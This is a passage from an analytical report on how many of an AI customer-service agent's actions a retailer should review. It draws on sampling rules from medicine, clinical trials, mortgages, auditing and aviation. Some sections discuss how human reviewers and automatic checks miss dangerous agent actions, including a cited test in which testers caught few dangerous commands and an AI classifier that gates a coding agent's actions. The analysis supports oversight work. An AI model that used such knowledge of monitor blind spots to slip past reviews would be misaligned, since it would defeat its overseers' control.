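where *N* is the number of actions in the stratum, *w* the cost of an error, *p* the expected error rate and *t* the time a review takes. This gives the most precise estimate of the total cost of errors for a given amount of reviewing time. The square roots soften the effect of differences: if refunds took four times as long to check, they would get half as many reviews, not a quarter.

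Suppose the retailer makes the guesses below, which add up to about 40 errors a week, and all reviews take equally long.

| Stratum | Actions a week | Expected error rate | Cost of an error | Reviews by volume | Reviews by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 14,840 | 0.05% | £5 | 254 | 40 |
| Changes to orders and addresses | 4,000 | 0.5% | £20 | 69 | 140 |
| Refunds | 1,000 | 1.2% | £60 | 17 | 160 |

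If the guesses are right, allocating reviews by risk raises the chance of finding at least one error in a week from 49% to 93%, with no extra work for the staff. If reviewers catch only half the errors they review, the chance rises from 29% to 73%.

The guesses may be wrong, and this division makes a high error rate hard to detect among actions that get few reviews. Finding no errors in forty lookups does not rule out an error rate of 7.5%, which would mean more than 1,100 errors a week. The retailer should set a minimum number of reviews for every stratum, and it can pool several weeks' results where the numbers are small. Bodkin and colleagues similarly want auditors to choose some audits at random, within strata if necessary, to follow trends.

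When reviewers check a different share of actions in each risk group, the results need weighting before they can be used to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the reviewers find two errors in 160 refunds, one in 140 changes and none in 40 lookups. They reviewed 16% of refunds, so each refund error represents 6.25 errors, and 3.5% of changes, so the one error there represents about 29. The estimate is 12.5 + 28.6 + 0, or about 41 errors a week, which is a rate of 0.21%. Without weighting, three errors in 340 reviews would give a rate of 0.88%, or 175 errors a week. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the actions they check, dividing the weighted estimate by 0.7 raises it to 59.

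This estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance deviation, is about 30, and most of that comes from the single error among the changes. Adding up the 95% limits for the strata doesn't help, because the lookups alone would contribute 1,100 possible errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining several cautious limits gives a result far more pessimistic than 95% suggests.

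Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weighting in a method that sends every doubtful decision to a person and spot-checks the rest at random. They prove that the share of errors escaping review stays close to a chosen target, but the guarantee is weak when there are few errors. If the retailer spot-checked one action in 58, the permitted gap between that share and the target after a week with 40 errors would be at least 58/40, or more than 100%, which would make the guarantee meaningless. After a year, the gap could be as small as three percentage points. The proof also assumes that reviewers are never wrong.

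### Related errors and the effective sample

Reviewers may prefer to check whole conversations, since they often have to read the conversation to judge any action in it. But if the agent has identified the wrong customer, every later action in the conversation may be wrong too. Reviewers then learn less from four actions in one conversation than from four in different conversations.

Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing language models' cultural values, credits to Leslie Kish:

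design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of actions sampled from each conversation, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. The effective sample size is the number of reviews divided by the design effect. Suppose the retailer's 340 reviews cover 85 conversations of four actions each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1.6, the effective sample is about 212, and the limit after a week with no errors found rises from 0.88% to roughly 1.4%. If *ρ* were 1, the effective sample would be 85 and the limit 3.5%.

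The value of 0.2 is only a plausible guess. Khurdi found correlations of 0.12 to 0.31 in most of the data, but between repeated runs of the same task rather than between steps in one conversation. The effect can be much larger. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, reports that accounting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to cutting the sample to one-ninth of its size.

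Checking whole conversations can still be the better choice if reading the conversation takes most of the time and checking three more actions adds little time. Staff could then check all four actions in 340 conversations, which makes 1,360 actions and, at the same correlation, an effective sample of 850. The retailer should not count those 1,360 actions as if they were unrelated.

Errors in different conversations can also share a cause. A wrong price in the database might cause errors in hundreds of conversations in one afternoon. A random sample of single actions from the whole week still gives an unbiased estimate of that week's error rate, because the selection is random even if the errors are not. It is weaker evidence about the next week, when the prices may be right but a sale may bring requests the agent has never handled. Four weeks without an error give 1,360 clean reviews, but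 these cover only the conditions that arose in those weeks.

### Errors too rare to sample

Even if staff review every action in a period and find no errors, the rule of three means the underlying rate could still be as high as three errors per period of that length. For example, a year in which all 8,320 irreversible actions were correct would not rule out three harmful ones a year in future.

To show that its agent makes a catastrophic error, such as deleting the customer database, less than once in a million actions, the retailer would need three million actions without one. Reviewing that many at 340 a week would take 170 years. Staff would presumably notice a missing database without any review, so every action can count towards the total. But the agent takes about a million actions a year, so reaching three million would still take almost three years, and few versions of an agent stay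 in service that long.

Aircraft engineers met a more extreme form of this problem earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) starts with the same formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and applies it to a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

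Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by starting from an observer's beliefs. If the observer knows nothing beforehand and the software then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After software runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is one in two. An observer can claim much more only if they already had strong confidence in the software before testing. For example, someone who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the software will probably run for a million must in effect have believed so beforehand.

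Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini show that in test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to expose frequent faults before rare ones.

### Replies to the argument

The case for an agent's safety can be built one period at a time, so nobody has to prove at the outset that it will be safe for decades. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this might work for a new type of aircraft. Regulators need enough confidence for the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying, and those months then supply evidence for the next period and a larger fleet. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that has taken a million actions without a catastrophe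 has a 95% chance of taking the next 50,000 without one. That covers two and a half weeks at the retailer, which would then repeat the calculation with a slightly longer record. Somebody still bears the risk while the record is short, and the aircraft argument also relies on some initial confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all, which is harder to justify for a language model.

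Developers can also gather evidence faster through simulation. Butler and Finelli accepted that very slow systems are an exception: if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to 16 days. An aircraft's flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so simulation saves no time. A customer-service agent falls somewhere in between, and a developer can run many simulated conversations at once. Looking back at the argument 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They added that doubt then shifts to the test itself, including the method for deciding whether each result is right. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged one simulated conversation in a thousand, three million conversations would produce 3,000 false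 flags for people to sort through.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a language model gives harmful answers. They made deliberately unsafe versions of models by altering their internal activity, collected harmful answers from these versions, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. With about 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method solves part of the problem, but it works on chosen test questions and needs access to the model's workings. The study also measured written answers rather than actions.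 Rewording a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so the result for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to another customer's wording.

A screen and a reviewer that each miss one error in a thousand will together miss one in a million only if their misses are unrelated. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people also did worst on the commands that the automatic check had missed. Confirming that two checks fail independently at very low rates would take as much testing as measuring their combined failure rate directly.

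Littlewood and Strigini say that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They also suggest that some systems could start with less strict requirements, which would make it clear that someone is deciding how much risk to accept. The retailer can also limit which tools the agent gets. Removing the tool that can delete the customer database is much easier than showing that the agent will never misuse it.

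## Sampling rates set by rule in medicine, finance and aviation

Laboratories, mortgage lenders, auditors and airlines also check only part of the work they are responsible for, and regulators often decide how much. Some rules set a percentage, some set a level of statistical confidence, and others leave the number to whoever does the checking. Most of the evidence on whether these checks work comes from medicine.

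### One in ten negative smears

Screeners examine cervical smears under a microscope for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. A pathologist sees the slides they think are abnormal, but a slide read as normal might never get a second look, so a missed cancer could go untreated. US federal regulations (42 CFR 493.1274) therefore require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cases their screeners have read as normal. The laboratory chooses these cases at random but must include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or experienced screener then rereads every slide from each chosen case before the patient gets the result.

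Each year the laboratory must count how often rescreening changed a result. It must also give screeners feedback on their performance. When a new smear shows a serious abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine the patient's earlier negative smears.

The 10% figure seems to be based more on custom than on calculation. In the underlying 1988 law, Congress suggested random rescreening and extra attention to high-risk groups but named no percentage, and the regulation does not derive one from an expected error rate. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) apply the 10% to each screener separately, so a laboratory cannot meet its quota without checking its weakest screener.

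Rereading a 10% sample would correct only a tenth of the missed abnormalities, even if rescreeners caught every one in the sample. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, a paper on measuring screeners' accuracy, cites evidence that rescreeners recognise only 30% of missed abnormalities when any atypical cells count as abnormal, and none when only more serious changes count. At the 30% rate, the rule corrects about 3% of all missed abnormalities.

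The low catch rate also leads the laboratory to overestimate its own sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 slides are abnormal and the screeners find 800. About 20 of the 200 missed slides land in the 10% sample, and the rescreeners recognise six. The laboratory multiplies six by ten, concludes that it missed 60, and calculates its sensitivity as 800/860, or 93%, when the true figure is 80%. If the rescreeners had recognised none, the laboratory would have reported 100%. In practice, according to the same paper, most US laboratories report sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies have found that routine screening has a sensitivity of around 80%.

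Laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom have used a method that avoids much of this error. Someone takes a quick look at each slide before the full screening, and the laboratory later checks how many of the abnormal slides found by the full screening were also flagged in the quick look. If the quick look flagged 400 of the 800 that the full screening found, its catch rate was 50%. If it also flagged 100 abnormal slides that the full screening missed, the full screening probably missed about 200 in total, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. The calculation assumes that the two readings miss slides independently, but some slides are hard for everyone, so the result will probably still be somewhat too high.

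This method needs many errors that both readers could have found. The retailer's reviewers see about one error a week, so planting errors is still the more practical way to measure their catch rate.

### A quick look at every slide

Laboratories in Wales gave every slide read as negative or inadequate a second look lasting about 60 seconds, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme. Experts had recommended this rapid review over a full rereading of 10% of slides because studies had found it as sensitive in preventing missed abnormalities. All Welsh laboratories were using some form of rapid review when the national programme began in 1999, as were 96% of those in England. At least two Welsh laboratories mixed known abnormal slides into the queue to test whether rapid review worked.

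If a full reading takes ten minutes, rereading 10% of slides in full takes the same staff time as a one-minute look at every slide. The quick look can miss a much larger share of errors and still correct more in total, because it covers ten times as many slides. If full rereading catches 30% of the errors in its sample, the quick look corrects more errors overall if it catches more than 3%.

The retailer's 340 random reviews take about 27 hours a week, at just under five minutes each. In the same time, staff could check some 3,260 actions for 30 seconds each, and these would include between six and seven harmful errors instead of 0.7. But a quick check works only for errors visible in the record, as an abnormality is visible on a smear. Staff might catch a refund larger than the order, but not a misunderstanding that is clear only from the conversation.

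### Checking trial records against hospital files

In a clinical trial, hospitals enter data into a shared database. Trial organisers have traditionally sent monitors to each hospital to compare the entries with the patients' original files, a process called source data verification. For many years, monitors often checked every entry. A 2021 Cochrane review led by Katharina Klatte cites an estimate that this checking took up to a quarter of a trial's budget, although nobody had clearly shown that it improved the data or protected patients.

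Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, report the ADAMON experiment, which randomly assigned 213 hospitals and clinics in 11 non-commercial trials of low or intermediate risk to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors verified all the data for all patients. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but generally checked other key data for only 20% of patients, or 50% at intermediate-risk sites with noticeable problems. At each intermediate-risk site, they also checked all of one patient's data to look for systematic errors. Low-risk trials required only one visit per site.

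The researchers assigned whole sites because a monitor who finds a fault retrains the staff, which affects every patient there. Independent auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites without knowing which regime each site had followed. They counted major faults that the monitoring had failed to prevent or correct, such as enrolling an ineligible patient or failing to report a serious adverse event.

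The auditors found at least one major fault for 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found almost no difference between the regimes. Given the uncertainty in that result, extensive monitoring might reduce the share of patients with a major fault by 8.2 percentage points at most. It took 2.7 times as many hours on site as risk-adapted monitoring.

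A smaller French experiment, OPTIMON, was less favourable to sampling. According to Klatte and colleagues, it randomised 83 sites in 22 studies and analysed 759 patients at 68 of those sites. Major faults remained for 40% of patients under risk-based monitoring and 34% under full checking. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a relative difference of up to 11%, but the data were compatible with a relative difference of 22%, so they could not show that risk-based monitoring was good enough. Breaches of eligibility rules affected 12% of patients under risk-based monitoring and 6% under full checking, although consent faults were rarer under risk-based monitoring.

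Klatte and colleagues combined the two experiments and concluded, with moderate certainty, that risk-based monitoring is not inferior to full checking. They estimated a 3% higher risk of a remaining major fault, with a plausible range from about 20% lower to 33% higher. Risk-based monitoring is probably much cheaper without being much worse. In OPTIMON, full checking cost 3.4 times as much once travel and monitors' time were included.

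A third experiment tested whether monitors needed to visit at all. It was part of START, an international trial of HIV treatment with 196 sites. Every site checked its own records twice a year, and statisticians examined the incoming data centrally. *Investigating the Efficacy of Clinical Trial Monitoring Strategies* (Huppler Hullsiek, Kagan and colleagues, 2014) explains that the experiment was run because monitors commonly travelled to verify data with little evidence that doing so was efficient or effective. The organisers sent monitors once a year to 99 sites chosen at random and not to the other 97.

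*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) reports violations for 134 of 2,107 participants (6.4%) at sites that received monitoring visits and 85 of 2,264 (3.8%) at sites that did not. The higher figure means the visits uncovered more violations, since the experiment counted only those found and had no later audit to count those that remained. The visits found about 55 more participants with violations than the other sites' rate would predict. They cost just over $2 million in total, or roughly $37,000 per additional participant. None of the violations involved fraud, and many of the consent violations were missing signature pages. Wyman Engen and colleagues judged the visits to be of limited value to the trial.

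### Finding faults and correcting them

ADAMON also recorded whether the faults that monitors found were corrected. For patient consent, where the records were detailed enough to compare, monitors had noted faults in 432 cases. Auditors later found 134 of these still uncorrected and 76 others that the monitors had missed, so more of the remaining faults were known than undetected. Brosteanu and colleagues add that in some trials the response to monitors' reports was too weak to deal with systematic problems. An organisation that leaves known faults uncorrected in this way would gain more by acting on its findings than by increasing its sample.

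The monitoring also did not seem to prevent new faults, since patients who joined later at the same site did not consistently have fewer. Brosteanu and colleagues trace many of the faults to trial rules that were needlessly complicated or ambiguous, which checking could not fix. The retailer's returns policy might have the same problem. If the agent keeps refunding the wrong delivery charge because two paragraphs of its instructions conflict, someone has to rewrite the instructions.

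Sampling gave an accurate picture of how common faults were. Monitors found faults for 62.0% of the patients they checked under the extensive regime and 64.1% under the risk-adapted one. But faults affecting patients outside the sample went uncorrected, and this may have mattered for serious adverse events. Among events that a site had reported late or not at all, 31% were never reported under risk-adapted monitoring, compared with 18% under extensive monitoring. The overall count of patients with faults does not distinguish late reports from missing ones.

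Checking less can also shift work to other staff. Klatte and colleagues describe a French study of 126 patients in which monitors verified either everything or only the key data. The lighter check took 140 hours instead of 317, but it left 587 more questions for data managers and hospital staff to resolve. Resolving them took an estimated 294 hours, more than the 177 hours saved on monitoring.

Two other studies in the same review tested whether central data could identify the sites most in need of a visit. In one, monitors found major or critical faults at 11 of 12 sites flagged by a statistical score, but at only two of nine comparison sites. The other matched 42 visits triggered by warning signs with 42 visits to similar sites without them. Monitors found new major or critical faults in 88% of the triggered visits and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap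 widened to 86% against 60% when the researchers excluded faults in renewing patients' consent, as they had decided to do before the first analysis. These results give targeting some support, but the untriggered sites also had many faults, so an organisation that visited only suspicious sites would have badly underestimated its problems elsewhere.

### The current rule for clinical trials

The international guideline for clinical trials now supports sampling without setting a percentage. The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), lets monitors check samples of reported data against the source records. They may need to adjust the sample size if earlier results suggest poor data. They must still verify the data that the trial's monitoring plan identifies as most critical, and central analysis can reduce or replace site visits. Galio (2026)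 reports in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* that the main part of the guideline took effect in the EU in July 2025 and that the US Food and Drug Administration released its final version that September.

Where relevant, the trial's sponsor sets acceptable ranges in advance. A result outside a range leads to an evaluation of whether there is a systematic problem, and serious breaches require a search for the root cause. A percentage rule, by contrast, doesn't specify how many errors should prompt action. For example, the retailer could investigate whenever one week's 340 random reviews find two or more harmful errors. With an error rate of 0.2% and perfect reviewers, that would happen by chance about once every seven weeks. With a rate of 1%, it would happen in 85% of weeks.

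### Mortgages: a random sample and a targeted one

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures US lenders against borrowers who default, and Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders. Both depend on paperwork that others prepared, so both require lenders to recheck a share of their loans after closing. The lender again verifies the borrower's income, employment and savings, and reviews the property valuation.

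In 2024, the FHA handbook required lenders with up to 3,500 FHA loans a year to review at least 10% of them. Larger lenders could instead review a random sample big enough to estimate the rate of defective loans to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Fannie Mae likewise accepted a 10% random sample or a statistical one. Both also required targeted reviews. For example, FHA lenders had to review every loan that fell seriously behind within its first six payments, since an early default can be a sign of fraud or careless approval.

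The usual formula for the statistical option is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.02²

where *p* is the expected share of defective loans. If 5% are defective, a lender with 100,000 loans needs about 460 reviews, compared with 10,000 under the 10% rule.

A margin of two percentage points is reasonable when several loans in a hundred have defects, but it would be useless to the retailer, whose expected error rate is 0.2%. The formula would give a sample of just 20 reviews, which would almost always contain no errors. An organisation that adopts this rule has to choose a margin that is small compared with the error rate it wants to measure.

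The lender needs to tally the random and targeted samples separately, because loans that default early are more likely to be defective. But if it reviewed only early defaults, it would miss defective loans that borrowers are still repaying.

Lenders must report fraud and other serious findings to the FHA, and Fannie Mae can make a lender buy back a loan that broke its rules. This gives lenders a financial reason to prevent defects, but perhaps also to avoid looking too hard for them. Nobody appears to have tested the 10% rate in an experiment like ADAMON, so it is hard to say how many bad loans it prevents.

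### Auditors and the risk they can accept

Auditors of US public companies follow AS 2315, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board standard that sets no percentage of items to check. The auditor first decides how large an error in an account would be tolerable, given what investors need to know. Each item larger than that amount generally gets an individual check, and the auditor samples the rest, taking a larger sample when the tolerable error is smaller.

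Sample size also depends on how much the auditor can rely on other checks. An appendix to the standard sets out the relationship as

*TD* = *AR* ÷ (*IR* × *CR* × *AP*)

*AR* is the risk the auditor will accept that a significant error survives all the checks. *IR* is the risk that such an error arises, *CR* is the risk that the company's own controls miss it, and *AP* is the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it. *TD* is the risk the auditor can then accept that the sample misses it.

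Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% overall risk and assumes that an error is certain to arise. With no other checks to rely on, the sample may carry a risk of only 5%. If the auditor can tolerate errors affecting 5% of the account and expects to find none, the rule of three gives a sample of about 60 items. If the company's controls and the auditor's other procedures would each miss half of such errors, the sample may carry a risk of 0.05/(0.5 × 0.5), or 20%, and 32 items are enough. If the controls would miss only a tenth and the other procedures still miss half, the formula gives 100%, which implies that no sample is needed. The standard warns against treating the model as a complete formula, and auditors must still test every significant account in some way.

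Multiplying the risks is valid only if the checks' misses are unrelated. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, multiplying would have predicted that 9.5% of the commands got past both the automatic check and the testers, but the actual figure was 10.4%. The error could be much larger where the checks miss the same things, for example because a screen and a reviewer both rely on the agent's summary.

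When a sample contains an error, the auditor projects it onto the whole account. If £10,000 of transactions sampled from a £500,000 account are overstated by £200, the projected overstatement is £10,000. The auditor compares this with the tolerable amount, leaving a margin in case the sample is unrepresentative, and also considers the cause. A deliberate error may be more worrying than an accidental one of the same size, because whoever committed it may have concealed others.

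Of these rules, this one puts the retailer's decisions in the most useful order. Managers would first decide how much harm they can tolerate and assess the evidence that their other checks work, then use both to set the number of reviews.

### Watching ordinary flights

Airlines learn about many problems from incident reports, but a crew reports only what it notices and thinks worth mentioning. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Texas worked with US airlines to develop Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA). A trained observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and records the difficulties the crew meets, the errors it makes and how it handles both. The crew can refuse the observer. The records do not identify the pilots, and the airline agrees not to use them for discipline.

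Organisers usually try to observe enough flights in each fleet and type of operation to compare them, rather than a fixed percentage, within what the available observers can cover in a month or two. For a large airline this may mean a few hundred flights. If crews skip part of a checklist on 20% of flights, observing 50 flights in one fleet gives an estimate accurate to about 11 percentage points either way, and observing 300 across the airline narrows that to about 4.5. Neither sample is large enough to measure the accident rate. After 300 flights without an accident, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100 flights, which is far above any plausible rate for an airline.

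Accidents are rare, so LOSA counts much more common events. The Texas researchers found at least one crew error on most of the flights they observed. The great majority of these errors had no consequences, and crews could not have reported the many they failed to notice. A typical example is an approach that is too fast and too high but ends in a normal landing. Flight-data recorders can show the speed and height, but an observer also learns whether the pilots noticed and why they carried on.

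Continental Airlines carried out such audits in 1996 and 2000. After acting on the first findings, it reported marked improvements in approaches and the use of checklists. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the audits. Pilots may also fly more carefully with an observer behind them, which would make errors look rarer than they are. A retailer avoids this observer effect if it picks conversations at random after they have ended.

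The retailer could use the same idea by having reviewers record errors that the agent corrected itself. Suppose the agent opens the wrong order in 5% of conversations but usually corrects this before changing anything. Reviewers who read 85 conversations in full would have a 99% chance of seeing this at least once, but they might go weeks without finding a harmful error. A rise in corrected errors could therefore be an early warning. It is uncertain how well corrected errors would predict harmful ones, since an agent might become better at correcting one kind of mistake while making more of another.

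### Applying the rules to an agent

These rules would require very different numbers of reviews for the retailer's 19,840 reversible actions a week. The table assumes that the error rate is 0.2% and that reviewers catch every error. For the audit method, 0.2% is the tolerable error rate.

| Rule | Reviews a week | Harmful errors in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of actions, as for smears | 1,984 | 4 |
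| Margin of two percentage points, as for large FHA lenders | 20 | 0.04 |
| Audit method, no other checks | 1,500 | 3 |
| Audit method, two other checks that each miss half of errors | 805 | 1.6 |

The staff have time for 340, which is enough only for the mortgage formula, and only because that formula's margin is far too wide for the purpose. The retailer could spread the audit method's sample over several weeks, but it would then have to assume that the agent does not change during that time.

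Past samples are a safer guide to current work for people than for AI agents. A smear screener's ability can change through training or fatigue, but it rarely changes overnight, so last month's sample is a fair guide to this month's work. An agent can change in a minute when someone edits its instructions. If an update on a Saturday morning raised the error rate from 0.2% to 2%, the average for that Monday-to-Sunday week would be only about 0.7%, which is neither version's error rate. Reviewers need to record the version alongside each action and calculate a separate rate for each version.

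Errors by people are also partly independent. One careless screener does not make the one at the next microscope careless, so New York's quota for each person makes sense. A retailer's agent may handle thousands of conversations with the same instructions and the same faults, so dividing its work by conversation or shift would reveal little. It is more useful to divide the work by kind of task and by version of the agent.

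All these rules also require that someone can establish the right answer. A laboratory can compare many smears with later biopsies, and a lender can ask an employer what a borrower earns. But even trial monitors, who have the original files, disagree about what counts as a fault. The START researchers had to revise their definition of a consent violation because sites recorded these violations inconsistently. ADAMON's auditors worked from detailed manuals written for each trial, mostly in pairs, and took 2.6 hours per patient on average.

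Whether an agent's action was right may depend on what a customer meant by "the larger one", or on whether a goodwill refund was generous or wrong. The retailer expects 0.7 harmful errors in its weekly sample of 340 actions. If two reviewers disagreed about just 1% of the sample, or three or four actions, the measured error rate would depend mostly on which of them did the review. Before deciding how many actions to sample, the retailer needs to write down examples of harmful errors and test whether its reviewers apply them in the same way.

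## Actions that always go to a person

The retailer reviews all 160 of its agent's irreversible actions each week and samples the rest. Irreversibility is a crude test, since some permanent errors are trivial. It also leaves out changes to a supplier's bank details, which staff can reverse in seconds, though a payment may already have gone to the wrong account. The retailer needs a better way to choose its always-review categories, the kinds of action that go to a person every time.

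### Building a category

Staff can start by scoring each kind of action on five properties. The cut-offs below are examples, and another business would choose its own.

| Property | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Damage under $100 | $100 to $1,000 | Over $1,000, or harm to health or privacy |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it fully | Staff can undo part of it, or only for a while | Nobody can undo it |
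| Reach | Stays in the retailer's records | Affects one customer | Sends money or data to an outsider |
| Novelty | The agent does it every day | This version has rarely done it | New tool, recipient or kind of request |
| Legal duty | None | The law requires a record | The law requires a person to decide |

A 2 for legal duty is enough by itself to send an action to a person. A 2 for both severity and reversibility should also be enough, even if the action is routine. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because several harmless properties could outweigh one grave one. Reach matters partly because the retailer cannot order another company to return money or delete data. Novelty matters because the agent's past record is a poor guide to an action it has never taken.

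Staff have to translate the scores into facts that software can check, because it cannot look up how severe an action is. For example, the software might hold any payment that exceeds a set amount, goes to an account the retailer has never paid, or follows a change of bank details within seven days. It applies this test after the agent requests the payment and before any money moves. Staff can run the same test on a few months of old logs to see how many actions it would have held each week.

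Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working test of this kind for a coding agent. Tools that can only read or search run freely, and so do edits inside the user's project folder, because programmers can review and reverse those edits later. An AI model checks most other actions against more than twenty default rules before they run. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Because a model makes the decision at this stage, the product is useful as a guide to writing the test but does not provide evidence about human review.

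### When a review is worth its cost

A person should approve an action beforehand when the expected loss the reviewer would prevent exceeds the cost of the review and the delay:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R* + *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is a harmful error, and *c* is the catch rate. *L* is the loss that stopping the error avoids, *R* is the cost of the reviewer's time, and *D* is the cost of making everyone wait, including customers whose correct requests a reviewer wrongly refuses.

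Suppose a review takes five minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, and reviewers catch 70% of errors. All the figures in this comparison are guesses.

| | $20 refund | $5,000 irreversible payout |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Loss if it goes through | $20 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss prevented | $0.17 | $7.00 |
| Reviewer's time | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Delay | $0.50 | $2.00 |
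| Decision | Let it through, and sample | Hold for approval |

Even if complaints and lost business tripled the damage, reviewing the refund would cost $3 and prevent only 50 cents of loss. Reviewing the payout would prevent slightly more loss than it costs. At these rates, review breaks even at a payment of about $3,200, which the retailer could use as the amount in its test.

But nobody knows the error rate for payouts. If it were 2%, each review would prevent $70 of loss, and if it were below about one in 780, reviews would cost more than they saved. The share of errors that reviewers catch matters just as much. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that catch rate and an error rate of 0.2%, reviewing the $5,000 payout would prevent only $1.36 of loss. The payouts would be just as dangerous, so this would be a reason to improve the reviews or limit what the agent can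 pay.

Whether a payment can be reversed affects *L*. If the bank lets the retailer cancel payments until midnight and staff check them every afternoon, prior approval prevents only the losses that the afternoon check could not recover. If those losses averaged $100 per wrong payment, prior approval would be worth 14 cents.

The rule treats a 1-in-500 chance of losing $5,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss, but not for one that would go bankrupt. The rule also ignores harm to other people unless somebody includes it in *L*. Where the law requires a person to decide, the calculation is irrelevant.

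### Lists in aviation and medicine

Aviation regulators have had to define "serious" precisely enough for an airline to apply the definition quickly. The US regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, published in the eCFR, requires operators to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, of any accident and of certain serious incidents. These incidents include a fire in flight, more than $25,000 of damage to other property, and a complete loss of information from over half of the cockpit's electronic displays. An injury counts as serious if, for example, it requires more than 48 hours in hospital. Dented skin on the aircraft does not count as substantial damage. An operator can apply most of these tests without working out who was at fault or how close the flight came to disaster.

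The EU's list, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015), is much longer. As adopted, it included bird strikes, hard landings and any rejected take-off. The crew that rejected the take-off may have done the right thing, but whatever made them stop could affect other flights. The retailer might also list every payment its software blocks, even though no money was lost.

Other entries require judgement. Pilots, for example, must report misreading their automation only if this endangered someone or could have done so. The parent law, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), also limits mandatory reports to occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety. The people responsible have 72 hours from learning of an occurrence to report it, according to guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (*How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance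 aviation safety?*).

Under US rules in the eCFR, the sponsor of a clinical trial must rapidly report any reaction that is serious, unexpected and suspected to come from the drug. The report must reach the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and all participating investigators within 15 calendar days after the sponsor decides that the case qualifies. Requiring all three conditions limits the number of reports, since a serious reaction that the sponsor already expected does not need this kind of report. The FDA's *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports* explains that an event may count as serious without causing death or a hospital stay, if in medical judgement it could endanger the patient. The sponsor must also identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them.

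These lists cover events such as engine fires, which an airline can only report afterwards. The retailer can write its own list the same way, with measurable thresholds and stated exclusions, but it has to decide separately which actions must wait for approval.

### Why the market access rule uses hard blocks

Some actions happen too fast for a person to approve. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to apply automatic limits before an order reaches the market. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity without these checks.

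The SEC's argument rests largely on the speed of trading programs, which could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and kept ordering 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person who spent five minutes reviewing each order would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Later losses at the broker Knight Capital show why such limits matter.

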